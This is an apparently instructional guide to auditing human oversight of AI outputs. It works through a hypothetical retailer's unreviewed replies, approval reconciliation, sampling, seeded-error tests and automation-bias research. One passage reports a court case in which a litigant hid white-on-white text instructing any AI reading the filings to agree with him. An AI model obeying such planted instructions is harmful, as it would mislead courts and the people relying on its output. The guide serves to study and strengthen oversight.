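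These 420 replies are strong evidence of missing review, but not proof. Someone could have approved a reply at 17:55 for sending later, or worked from home that evening. The auditor should check whether any of the 420 were approved before she reports the number. At the retailer, she finds no approvals, and nearly all the replies answer order-status questions, which fits the rule the administrator found.

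Time zone differences can distort this test. Mail servers often record times in UTC, while rotas use local time, which is an hour ahead in a British summer. A reply that a reviewer approved and sent at 08:30 would appear in the log at 07:30, before anyone was at work. The planned rota can also differ from actual attendance, so login records are better evidence, especially for holidays and weekends.

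Reviewing the 980 waiting replies at four minutes each would take 3,920 minutes. That is more than the whole team has in a day, and new replies keep arriving.

This test misses unreviewed outputs during the day. The retailer's order-status rule works at all hours, so if customers ask the same mix of questions by day as by night, it also sends about 300 of the 1,000 replies written between 08:00 and 18:00 without review, which would bring the true total to about 720 a day. A working-hours test would not flag those 300 because six reviewers were at their desks when the replies went out.

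### Matching every release to an approval

To find the daytime cases, the auditor needs a reconciliation, which is an accountant's term for comparing two lists that ought to agree. One list contains every output that took effect and the other every approval. For each released output, she looks for an approval that meets three conditions:

- it came before the release;
- it came from a named person;
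- it was for the same version of the output.

The auditor should take the list of releases from wherever the output takes effect, such as the mail server, the payment ledger or the database's change log. The inventory of release points shows which of these she needs. If she relies on the AI system's own history instead, she can miss outputs that left by another route.

Matching is easiest when both lists use the same reference number for each reply. To check whether the approved text is the one that was sent, the auditor can have software calculate a hash of each version, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one comma does. If the hashes match, the texts are almost certainly the same. She first has to remove automatic additions such as a legal footer, or every reply will fail the comparison.

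Five replies from one day at the retailer might look like this:

| Sent | Approval on file | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | 10:12, named reviewer, same text | Approved |
| 03:07 | None | No approval |
| 14:30 | 14:41, named reviewer, same text | Approval came after release |
| 11:05 | 11:02, "customer-care" account, same text | No named person |
| 15:20 | 15:10, named reviewer, different text | Nobody approved this version |

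A database can quickly compare a month of replies, which is about 72,000 rows. Most of the work is getting complete exports from two systems that different departments or vendors may run.

The auditor should also look for approvals with no matching release. Some will be for replies that a customer no longer needed. But if there are many such approvals, the list of releases is probably incomplete, and her count of unreviewed outputs will be too low.

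Hopkins describes a court case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, that shows why the condition about versions matters. A lawyer in Florida told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft, so if his account is right, he had caught the errors but his review did not keep them out of the filing.

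### Sampling when a full match is impossible

Some firms record approvals as initials on paper or as messages in a chat. The auditor must trace these by hand, so she has time to check only a sample. She picks released outputs at random and looks for a valid approval of each.

Suppose a share *p* of all released outputs has no valid approval. The chance that one randomly chosen output has valid approval is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, the chance that 59 outputs all have valid approval is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. With 58 it would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that brings the chance below 5%.

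If all 59 outputs in the auditor's sample are clean, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. This means that if the rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would be entirely clean less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%, which would also depend on what she had reason to believe before she took the sample.

For any other rate, the required sample is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ *p*.

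| Claim about the rate | Clean outputs needed | The same rate at 2,400 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 120 unreviewed replies a day |
| Below 1% | 299 | 24 a day |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.4 a day |

The last column is worth showing to the audit's readers because it translates "below 1%" into replies per day. Even after a sample of 299 clean outputs, nearly 24 replies a day could still be going out unreviewed. That may be tolerable for messages about parcels, but it would be a lot for payments.

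If one of the 59 outputs fails, the sample no longer supports the claim, and the auditor can't keep drawing until 59 in a row pass. If she had decided beforehand to allow one failure, she would have needed 93 outputs.

An average over a long period can also hide a short failure. If someone switched off the retailer's approval gate for one day in a year, that day's 2,400 replies would be only 0.27% of the annual total, and a random sample of 299 would miss them all about 44% of the time. The auditor should take separate samples from nights, weekends and the days after software updates, with 59 clean outputs from each to support a claim about that period.

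The worst mistake is to draw the sample from the approval log, because an output that nobody approved never appears there. Every sampled item will have an approval, however many outputs went out without one. If the daytime estimate is right, about 30% of the retailer's replies bypass review. A random sample of 59 sent replies would then have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing them all, while even 59,000 entries from the approval log would include none.

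This mistake is easy to make because a firm naturally provides the approval log when an auditor asks to see its reviews, and the log already has a reviewer's name on each line. Comparing the number of outputs sent with the number of approvals logged takes only a few minutes and exposes the problem. If the mail server sent 2,400 replies and the log contains 1,680 approvals, 720 replies are missing from the log, and the sample should include them.

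### Approvals that prove less than they seem to

Even when the list of releases is right, a match can be false. If several reviewers share an account, the log shows only that someone with the password approved the reply, not who it was or whether that person was at work. A temporary worker or a piece of software might also have access to the retailer's "customer-care" account.

An approval can also carry the name of someone who did not review the output. Hopkins cites *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither made nor certified them. Opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted her. An auditor can ask the reviewers named on a few approvals whether they gave them, and check the dates against the reviewers' leave.

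Software sometimes records approvals automatically. If the retailer's order-status rule filled in the approval field with the name of whoever created the rule, all 420 night-time replies would have an earlier approval of the same text by a named person, and the reconciliation would pass them all. The auditor could detect this from the approval times, because no reviewer approves replies at 03:00, or always exactly one second after the system writes them. The auditor should also ask the administrator which accounts can write to the approval log and whether any belong to programs.

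Bulk approvals by a person are harder to exclude, because each reply gets a record that meets all three conditions even if the reviewer never opened it. The reconciliation therefore gives a minimum number of unreviewed outputs. The auditor can flag approvals too close together for anyone to have read the text in between, and report them separately.

Text can change after approval without anyone editing it. The system may regenerate a reply when an order's status changes and send the new version under the old approval. Comparing hashes of the approved and sent texts catches this if the firm kept the text as it was at the moment of approval. If the approval record only links to the current text, the two versions will always match.

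The comparison should use the underlying file, not what appears on the screen. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, another of Hopkins's cases, a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings, mostly to instruct any AI system that read them to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide on the filings, so the hidden text had no effect on its decisions. But a reviewer at the retailer could approve a reply without seeing everything in it.

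Finally, the logs may be missing. If there are no approval records for three days in March, the auditor can't tell whether the replies sent on those days were reviewed, so she should put them in a separate category, "no evidence". If one of these replies is in her sample, she should treat it as a failure. Replacing it with a reply whose record survived would make the result look better than the evidence justifies. To find gaps, she can look for breaks in the reference numbers or for hours when the mail server sent replies but the approval log has no entries.

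### Reconstructing a single case

All of these tests check only for an approval. A case reconstruction is an attempt to trace everything that happened to a single output. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes this exercise as a "proof drill" in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). A team from several departments has a fixed time to assemble a short file on one recent case, complete enough for an independent reviewer to follow from beginning to end.

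The file needs four records:

1. **What happened.** The input that started the case, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times.
2. **Which system was running.** The version of the model, its instructions, the settings that shaped its behaviour and the approval of any important change to them.
3. **What the output relied on.** The main inputs that shaped the result and where they came from, in a form that a reviewer can verify.
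4. **Who was responsible.** The named owner for review and escalation, the checks that took place, a snapshot of the monitoring at the time, and the reasons and approvals for any important changes made afterwards.

Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a useful starting point for some processes, but he thinks the right limit depends on the risk and the context. He applies the exercise only to cases where the AI's output changed something consequential, such as the priority of a complaint. Firms can redact sensitive data or restrict access to it, as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence.

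At the retailer, the auditor picks a reply from the mail server's log. The reply, sent at 03:07 three weeks earlier, gave Thursday as the delivery day for a customer's parcel. Within a day, the team finds the customer's question, the reply and the rule that triggered it, and confirms that nobody approved it. But the vendor updates the model without telling the retailer, so nobody can tell which version generated the reply. The order record contains only the latest delivery status, so the team also can't tell whether the system made up the Thursday delivery or copied it from a record that was wrong at the time.

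By Bouzoukas's standard, this attempt has failed. Such a failure signals a gap in the firm's controls, which needs an owner, a repair and another test, but he stresses that it is "not proof of wrongdoing". It also doesn't prove that an output went unreviewed, since a reviewer may have read it carefully before the firm lost the record.

Even a successful attempt does not show that anyone reviewed the reply. The exercise tests the records and not the review, so the retailer could have produced a flawless file showing that nobody reviewed it. One case is also weak evidence about the rest. By the sampling formula, a single success with a randomly chosen case rules out only failure rates of 95% or more, and twelve monthly successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of 22%. Bouzoukas presents no trial of the method, so its value rests on his argument that exercises reveal gaps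 that are not visible in written plans. That argument seems right, though limited. The auditor should choose the case herself from the list of releases, because a firm that chooses its own will probably pick one with good records.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The records needed for these tests may not exist, and the EU AI Act requires fewer of them than one might expect. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor how it works in use.

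Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. It does not explicitly require other high-risk systems to log who approved an output, when, or in which version. A company could therefore have a compliant log and still be unable to carry out a reconciliation.

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

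Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a vendor runs the system, the approval history may be on the vendor's servers, so the deployer's contract should give it access. Six months is also short for an annual audit, because the logs from half the year may already have been deleted. IAPP lists proof of log retention among the things it expects smaller companies to overlook.

These rules have the same postponed dates as Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Even without a legal duty, the retailer should keep at least the reference number, time, approver and approved text of every reply for as long as data protection law permits.

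### Surveys of how often people check

Surveys suggest that the retailer is not unusual, though none counts unreviewed outputs. In the most relevant recent one, ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance and security around the world. Only 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said humans intervene only when alerted to a possible problem, and 20% didn't know.

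Even the 36% is a generous figure for prior approval, since "most" would include a firm that lets 40% of its AI's actions through without approval. (A separate ISACA release gives the figure as 40% rather than 36%.) The 20% who didn't know may be the more worrying result, because the respondents work in audit, security and similar fields and should be better placed than most employees to find out. The 36% is far below the 84% in the UK government research that the ICO cites, but both figures could be accurate, because checking outputs in some way is much easier to claim than approving most actions before they happen.

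University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked workers how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Of those who use AI at work, 34% said never, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes to very often. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025), by two of the survey's researchers, summarises this as two-thirds of employees having done so. That is correct, but it groups people who did it once with people who do it every day. The survey report warns that people tend to give socially acceptable answers, so the true figures may be higher.

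Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap*, a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults, found that 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. This is weaker evidence because Resume Now sells help with writing CVs and the 35% may include people with no AI output to review. Only 40% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work, and it is unclear whether the 35% is a share of those users or of all respondents.

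Usage data don't rely on people's memory, but they can be incomplete or misclassified. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions by AI agents) from customers who build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic's own model made these classifications without access to reviews that took place later in a customer's process.

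The 73% figure is also of little use to the retailer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. For emails alone, the share could be much higher or lower than 73%.

Other surveys ask about organisations' rules. McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), asked whether organisations had determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". The retailer has a written policy on this, so it could truthfully answer yes.

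## Checking whether reviewers catch errors

An approval that passes the reconciliation shows only that a named person clicked a button before that version of the reply went out, not that she compared the reply with the customer's order or would have noticed a wrong delivery date. A firm could have no unreviewed outputs and still send customers nearly every mistake its system makes. The auditor therefore needs the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they notice.

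Firms that rely on review don't necessarily know what share of errors their reviewers catch. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. According to the abstract, 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check the outputs. But only 31 people answered that question, so the figure represents about 23 respondents, and the researchers say the sample probably leans towards their own professional networks.

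Pan and colleagues report how many teams rely on people to review outputs, but not how many errors those people find. TinyFish, an AI company, goes further than the survey's findings when it claims in an article that none of the 86 compared results with and without the review step. The closest figure in the survey is that 39% compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or human workers, which tests the agent rather than its reviewers.

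### What the usual indicators can show

Most firms can produce some data on their reviewers, such as how long they take, how often they agree with each other, what reasons they give and how often they override the system. These data are more useful for identifying bad reviews than for confirming good ones.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. If only the 420 night-time replies skip review, the retailer's six reviewers handle 1,980 replies a day and have an average of 1.8 minutes for each. The auditor should look at the whole distribution, because reviewers could reach that average by spending 1.8 minutes on every reply or by giving 40% of them a careful four minutes and the other 60% about twenty seconds. An approval three seconds after the reply appeared on screen is strong evidence that nobody checked the order, but an approval after four minutes is much weaker evidence that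 somebody did, because the reviewer may have been on the phone.

Agreement between reviewers sounds more convincing than it is. Suppose two reviewers each approve 98% of replies without reading them and reject the rest at random. They will still agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%, of the replies. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

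For these two reviewers, kappa would be about zero. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that reviewers catch errors, because two people who trust the system's draft will both accept its mistakes.

Written reasons are useful if they contain a fact that the reviewer could have learned only by checking, such as the carrier's delivery date. A comment like "looks fine" doesn't show that the reviewer checked anything. Asking for reasons only when a reviewer rejects something can discourage rejections. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who must file a report after each override may let an output pass if they think they couldn't justify rejecting it. If the retailer wants reasons, approving a reply should take as much explanation as rejecting one.

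The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the system is good. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it may include minor edits, such as improving a greeting. Sterz and colleagues also mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel needed. The override rate is the most informative of these indicators if the auditor knows how often the system is wrong, but nearly useless otherwise.

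### A ceiling on the catch rate

Suppose reviewers see *N* outputs, a share *e* of which are wrong, and override a share *o* of them. Of those overrides, a share *q* correct a real error, and the others change outputs that were right. The reviewers therefore stop *q* × *o* × *N* errors out of *e* × *N*, and

catch rate = (*q* × *o*) ÷ *e* ≤ *o* ÷ *e*

because *q* cannot be more than 1. The catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the true error rate.

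If the retailer's system got 2% of replies wrong and the reviewers overrode 0.1%, then 10,000 replies would include 200 errors and ten overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, the reviewers would have stopped only 5% of the errors and let 190 through. An assurance from the process owner that the reviewers are conscientious would not change this.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is right once the operator has seen enough outputs for errors to have come up. At an error rate of 2%, fifty outputs have a 36% chance of containing no errors.

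The ceiling can show that review is working badly, but not that it is working well. The retailer's reviewers override 3% of replies, and dividing that by the 2% error rate gives a ceiling of 150%, which rules nothing out. The formula also counts only the errors that reviewers stop, so a reviewer who notices a wrong date but approves the reply anyway is counted as having missed it. The customer gets the wrong date either way, but the two failures need different remedies.

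### Measuring the true error rate

The auditor can't calculate the error rate from the reviewers' corrections, because those include only the errors the reviewers caught. Someone other than the reviewers has to recheck a random sample of the system's original, unedited drafts. If the auditor samples approved replies instead, she will measure only the errors that the reviewers missed, and the ceiling will be too high.

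The second checker should not know what the first reviewer decided. Ideally, she should also work out the right answer from the customer's order before she opens the draft. TinyFish describes an experiment with more than 7,000 labels in which people who saw a model's suggested labels moved their own towards them. Agreement rose from around 40% to as much as 87%, and people reported more confidence in their answers. When researchers used these labels as the correct answers for grading AI models, the models' scores rose by an average of 0.32 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A second checker who starts from the draft could make the retailer's system look better in the same way.

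At the retailer, two experienced employees from another team check 1,000 drafts and find a factual error in 20 of them, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. At four minutes per draft, the check takes 67 hours. The uncertainty matters less when the override rate is very low. If reviewers override 0.1% of drafts, they catch at most about 8% of the errors, even if the true error rate is only 1.2%.

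Some processes have no right answer to check against. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI system that watches recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. An error would be a score below the applicant's actual suitability, but a firm sees later job performance only for the people it hires. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add a legal difficulty. A person overseeing such a system would have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' intuition, rather than the provider's statistical measure of fairness. This makes it hard to tell whether automation bias has distorted her decision. In such cases, a second check measures disagreement between two people, and the auditor should report it as disagreement. The auditor can still measure factual errors, such as a qualification that the system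 misread.

The sample also gives a first estimate of the catch rate. According to the approval log, reviewers had corrected 13 of the 20 wrong drafts, or 65%, but with so few errors the confidence interval runs from 41% to 85%. Narrowing it by enlarging the sample takes a lot of reading, because at an error rate of 2% the checkers have to read 50 drafts on average to find each additional error.

### Seeded-error tests

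It is cheaper to plant the errors. A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real outputs to see whether reviewers notice it. This is a small-scale version of the empirical testing that Langer and colleagues describe. The retailer's auditor would go through these steps:

1. She collects errors that the system has really made, from complaints, past corrections and the 20 wrong drafts. She copies their types and rough proportions: wrong delivery dates, refunds that the policy doesn't allow, answers about another customer's order. Each seed must be clearly wrong, and the reviewer must be able to find this out from the information on her screen. Someone outside the review team confirms both.
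2. She creates invented customers whose email addresses belong to the firm, so that a seeded reply goes to her if a reviewer approves it. As a second barrier, the administrator sets the mail server to hold all messages to those addresses. They try this out with a harmless reply first. The invented orders must also stay out of the payment software, in case a seed promises a refund.
3. She tells the reviewers that tests will take place over the coming months, but not when. She also tells them how the firm will use the results. If they expect punishment for a miss, they may start rejecting anything doubtful.
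4. She releases the seeds into the ordinary queue at random times, including early mornings, when the backlog is longest. Nothing about their format or reference numbers should give them away.
5. She applies a scoring rule that she wrote beforehand. A reviewer who rejects the reply or corrects the wrong fact has caught the error. One who rewrites the greeting and leaves the wrong date has missed it.
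6. She shows the reviewers the seeds afterwards and asks, without recording names, whether they noticed any that they approved anyway.

The reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeds, or 70%. The usual exact 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from roughly 53% to 83%. If the true rate were 53%, reviewers would catch 28 or more of 40 only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 83%, they would catch 28 or fewer equally rarely. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 28, 13) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 29, 12) the upper one.

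With 100 seeds and the same 70% catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%. Forty seeds are enough to show that reviewers miss many errors, but too few to rank the six reviewers, who each get about seven. Even a reviewer who caught all seven would have an interval from 59% to 100%.

The auditor can now estimate how many wrong replies reach customers each day. At an error rate of 2%, the 420 unreviewed replies contain about 8 errors and the 1,980 reviewed replies contain about 40. Reviewers miss 30% of those 40, or 12, so about 20 wrong replies reach customers every day. Given the interval for the catch rate, the total is between 15 and 27. If the order-status rule also releases 300 daytime replies without review, the central estimate rises to 24 or 25.

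The result depends on how realistic the seeded errors are, which an auditor can check with Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio. This amounts to a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors that somebody seeded independently. Ghanem designed it for AI systems that test software written by related AI systems and may share their blind spots, but it also works for human reviewers. At the retailer, reviewers missed 7 of the 20 real errors (35%) and 12 of the 40 seeded errors (30%), a ratio of about 1.2. A ratio well above 1 would mean that real errors are harder to spot than seeded ones and that the 70% catch rate overstates the reviewers' performance. With only 20 real errors, the auditor can't distinguish 1.2 from 1. Ghanem ran no experiment, so there is also no established threshold for an acceptable ratio.

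### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who rejected every reply would catch all 40 seeded errors but would also reject every correct reply. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people tell a signal from noise, counting these false alarms as well as misses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to the oversight of AI in a 2024 paper on inaccurate and unfair outputs.

To find the false alarms, the auditor checks a typical day's 59 overrides at the retailer. In 31 of them, the system's facts were right and the reviewer changed the reply anyway. A typical day then looks like this:

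| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is wrong (about 40) | 28 caught | 12 missed |
| Reply is right (about 1,940) | 31 false alarms | 1,909 correctly approved |

The hit rate *H* is 70% and the false-alarm rate *F* is 1.6%. The theory separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong outputs (sensitivity, written *d*′) from her willingness to object (the criterion, *c*):

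*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal distribution. The retailer's reviewers have a *d*′ of about 2.7, so they can distinguish wrong replies from right ones fairly well. Their *c* is about 0.8, and a value above zero means they lean towards approval.

A manager may respond to a poor test by telling reviewers to be stricter. Under the theory's usual assumptions, reviewers with the same sensitivity could then catch 90% of errors, but they would also override about 8% of correct replies, or roughly 160 a day instead of 31. To catch more errors without more false alarms, they need a higher *d*′, which might come from having more time or seeing the order next to the reply.

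False alarms can also create errors, such as when a reviewer changes a correct delivery date to a wrong one. The auditor should count how many of the 31 false alarms created errors and subtract that number from the 28 errors that the reviewers stopped.

### When errors are rare

Airport security has a more extreme version of the retailer's problem, since hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, the software reveals the test and records the result. The airport can then track its catch rate, and screeners get feedback they almost never get from real bags.

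It also makes threats less rare, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), a laboratory simulation of baggage screening. Their volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to a change in criterion, meaning that people could still recognise a target about as well but had become more reluctant to report one.

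Comparing a reply with an order differs from searching an image, so the effect may be smaller or larger at the retailer, but it still gives the auditor a reason to limit the number of seeds per day. Reviewers already meet about 40 real errors a day. If she added all 40 seeds in one day, she would nearly double the error rate and might measure reviewers who were more alert than usual. Spread over 20 days, two seeds a day would raise the rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

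This becomes difficult with a very accurate system. At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers would see about two real errors a day, and adding two seeded errors would double that. The auditor could run the test over many months, or accept that the measured catch rate is probably too high and report it as an upper estimate.

A firm can also use the effect, as airports do, by seeding errors permanently so that reviewers expect them. The seeded catch rate then describes the process as it normally runs, but reviewers may catch fewer errors if the firm stops seeding. A firm can also show reviewers the outputs most likely to be wrong. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second AI model score each answer, then send experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. The experts see a higher proportion of errors, but a wrong answer that the second model is confident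 about can reach them only through the random sample.

### Experiments on automation bias

The retailer's reviewers lean towards approval, as research on automation bias would predict. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose worse when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. If a firm adds explanations to help reviewers catch errors, this result suggests using seeds to test whether the explanations help.

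Other experiments found less deference. In three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021, *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*) found no evidence that people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In an earlier study, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, but the civil servants were not. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made officials more careful.

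The European Commission's own experiment, which it publicised in January 2025, is the most relevant to Article 14. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In summer 2023, they had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust, and the professionals earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had.

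The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following its advice. The advice still changed their choices. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the discriminatory one they discriminated against women, and Italians were also disadvantaged.

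Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since people overrode even the fair AI to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants said they could judge an individual applicant better than the system could. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An audit should check whom reviewers' overrides favour as well as how often reviewers disagree with the system, for example by comparing which customers get an exception to the returns policy.

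TinyFish also summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI made decisions together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, mostly when the AI was the stronger one. Someone who could not have produced the better answer has trouble knowing which parts of it to overrule. The losses came from tasks with a fixed set of options. For tasks that involved creating something, the effect was positive but not statistically significant. Reviewing a reply involves both kinds of task, since the reviewer must approve or reject it but can also rewrite it.

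This evidence is too mixed to predict the retailer's catch rate. The mammogram readers deferred to AI too much and the Commission's professionals too little, but they did different tasks and had different reasons to trust themselves. Assuming that reviewers always defer, or that experienced staff never do, means relying on results from other workplaces. Forty seeds in the retailer's own process provide better evidence of its catch rate.

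### Four conditions for effective oversight

A seeded-error test reveals how many errors get through, but not why. Sterz and colleagues, a team from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, provide a useful framework for finding the cause. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | What the auditor could ask at the retailer |
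|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system's behaviour or its effects | Does rejecting a reply stop it, or does the system send it later anyway? |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and about what she can do | Does the approval screen show the carrier's delivery date? |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out, and can keep her attention on the task | How many hours does she review without a break? |
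| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk and weighs other interests properly | Does her bonus depend on speed? |

They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A firm therefore can't fairly blame a reviewer for missing a wrong date if her screen never showed her the right one.

The conditions also explain why one cause of error can look like another. Under time pressure, a reviewer may lack epistemic access because she has no time to open the order. In extreme cases, she may also lack causal power because the chance to intervene has passed. A system that is nearly always right can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues say could count as a failure of self-control or as intentions that no longer fit the job.

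Role conflicts are easy to overlook because the reviewer may be competent. In their example, an HR manager must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable. The retailer's reviewers would face a similar conflict if they also had to keep refunds down, because they would have a reason to approve an incorrect refusal.

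Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight can be more or less effective and don't specify how effective it must be. A reviewer could satisfy all four conditions reasonably well and still miss 30% of errors. The table is therefore most useful after a poor test result, when the auditor needs to know what to look into. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, adds that designers can't prevent bad intentions but may make good ones more likely by making oversight work more satisfying.

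### When managers discourage overrides

Sometimes reviewers have the power and knowledge to reject an output, but their organisation discourages them from doing so. The EDPS describes two such cases in public administration.

Robodebt was an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019 and looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It compared income data from the tax office with what people had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, and differences often led to a debt notice. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing and validating the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of fitting intentions because staff could in theory have overridden the system, but management had directed their efforts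 elsewhere.

Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change a person's category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the system. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

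An auditor could easily have misread a low override rate in either system as a sign that the algorithm worked well. Both systems would probably also have passed a check of formal authority, since the rules gave staff the power to object. The auditor therefore has to find out what happens to people who use that power. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a set of compliance questions for the EU AI Act. It covers when an override would be appropriate, whether overseers can go beyond a list of exceptional cases, and how the firm logs and traces what they do. The Polish advisers had no clear answer to the question of when an override would be appropriate.

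At the retailer, the auditor can look for overrides that a manager later reversed and ask reviewers in private what happened afterward. Answers to the anonymous question at the end of the seeded-error test can also help show whether reviewers noticed the errors they approved. If they noticed many of them, training them to spot errors would be pointless.

She should also read the performance targets. If the retailer pays a bonus for handling 33 replies an hour, the pace needed to clear the queue, a reviewer who takes four minutes to check each reply properly will never earn it.

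## Estimating how long an overnight failure would go unnoticed

The retailer's reviewers catch about 70% of the errors they see, but they see nothing between 18:00 and 08:00, while the order-status rule keeps sending about 30 replies an hour. Before anything fails, the auditor can use the rota and the list of alerts to estimate when somebody would notice if those replies started going wrong at 22:00, and how many customers would have a wrong answer by then.

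### The stages of the delay

Suppose that one carrier's tracking feed freezes at 22:00. The AI system goes on quoting the last delivery dates it received, and 20% of the automatic replies are now wrong. The night might go like this:

| Time | Event | Stage reached | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The feed freezes | The failure starts | – |
| 23:10 | A customer writes back that her parcel can't be arriving on Tuesday | A signal exists | 1 h 10 min |
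| 08:15 | A reviewer opens her message and corrects the date | A person sees the signal | 9 h 5 min |
| 09:30 | The reviewer reads a third message like it and tells the process owner | A person recognises a failure | 1 h 15 min |
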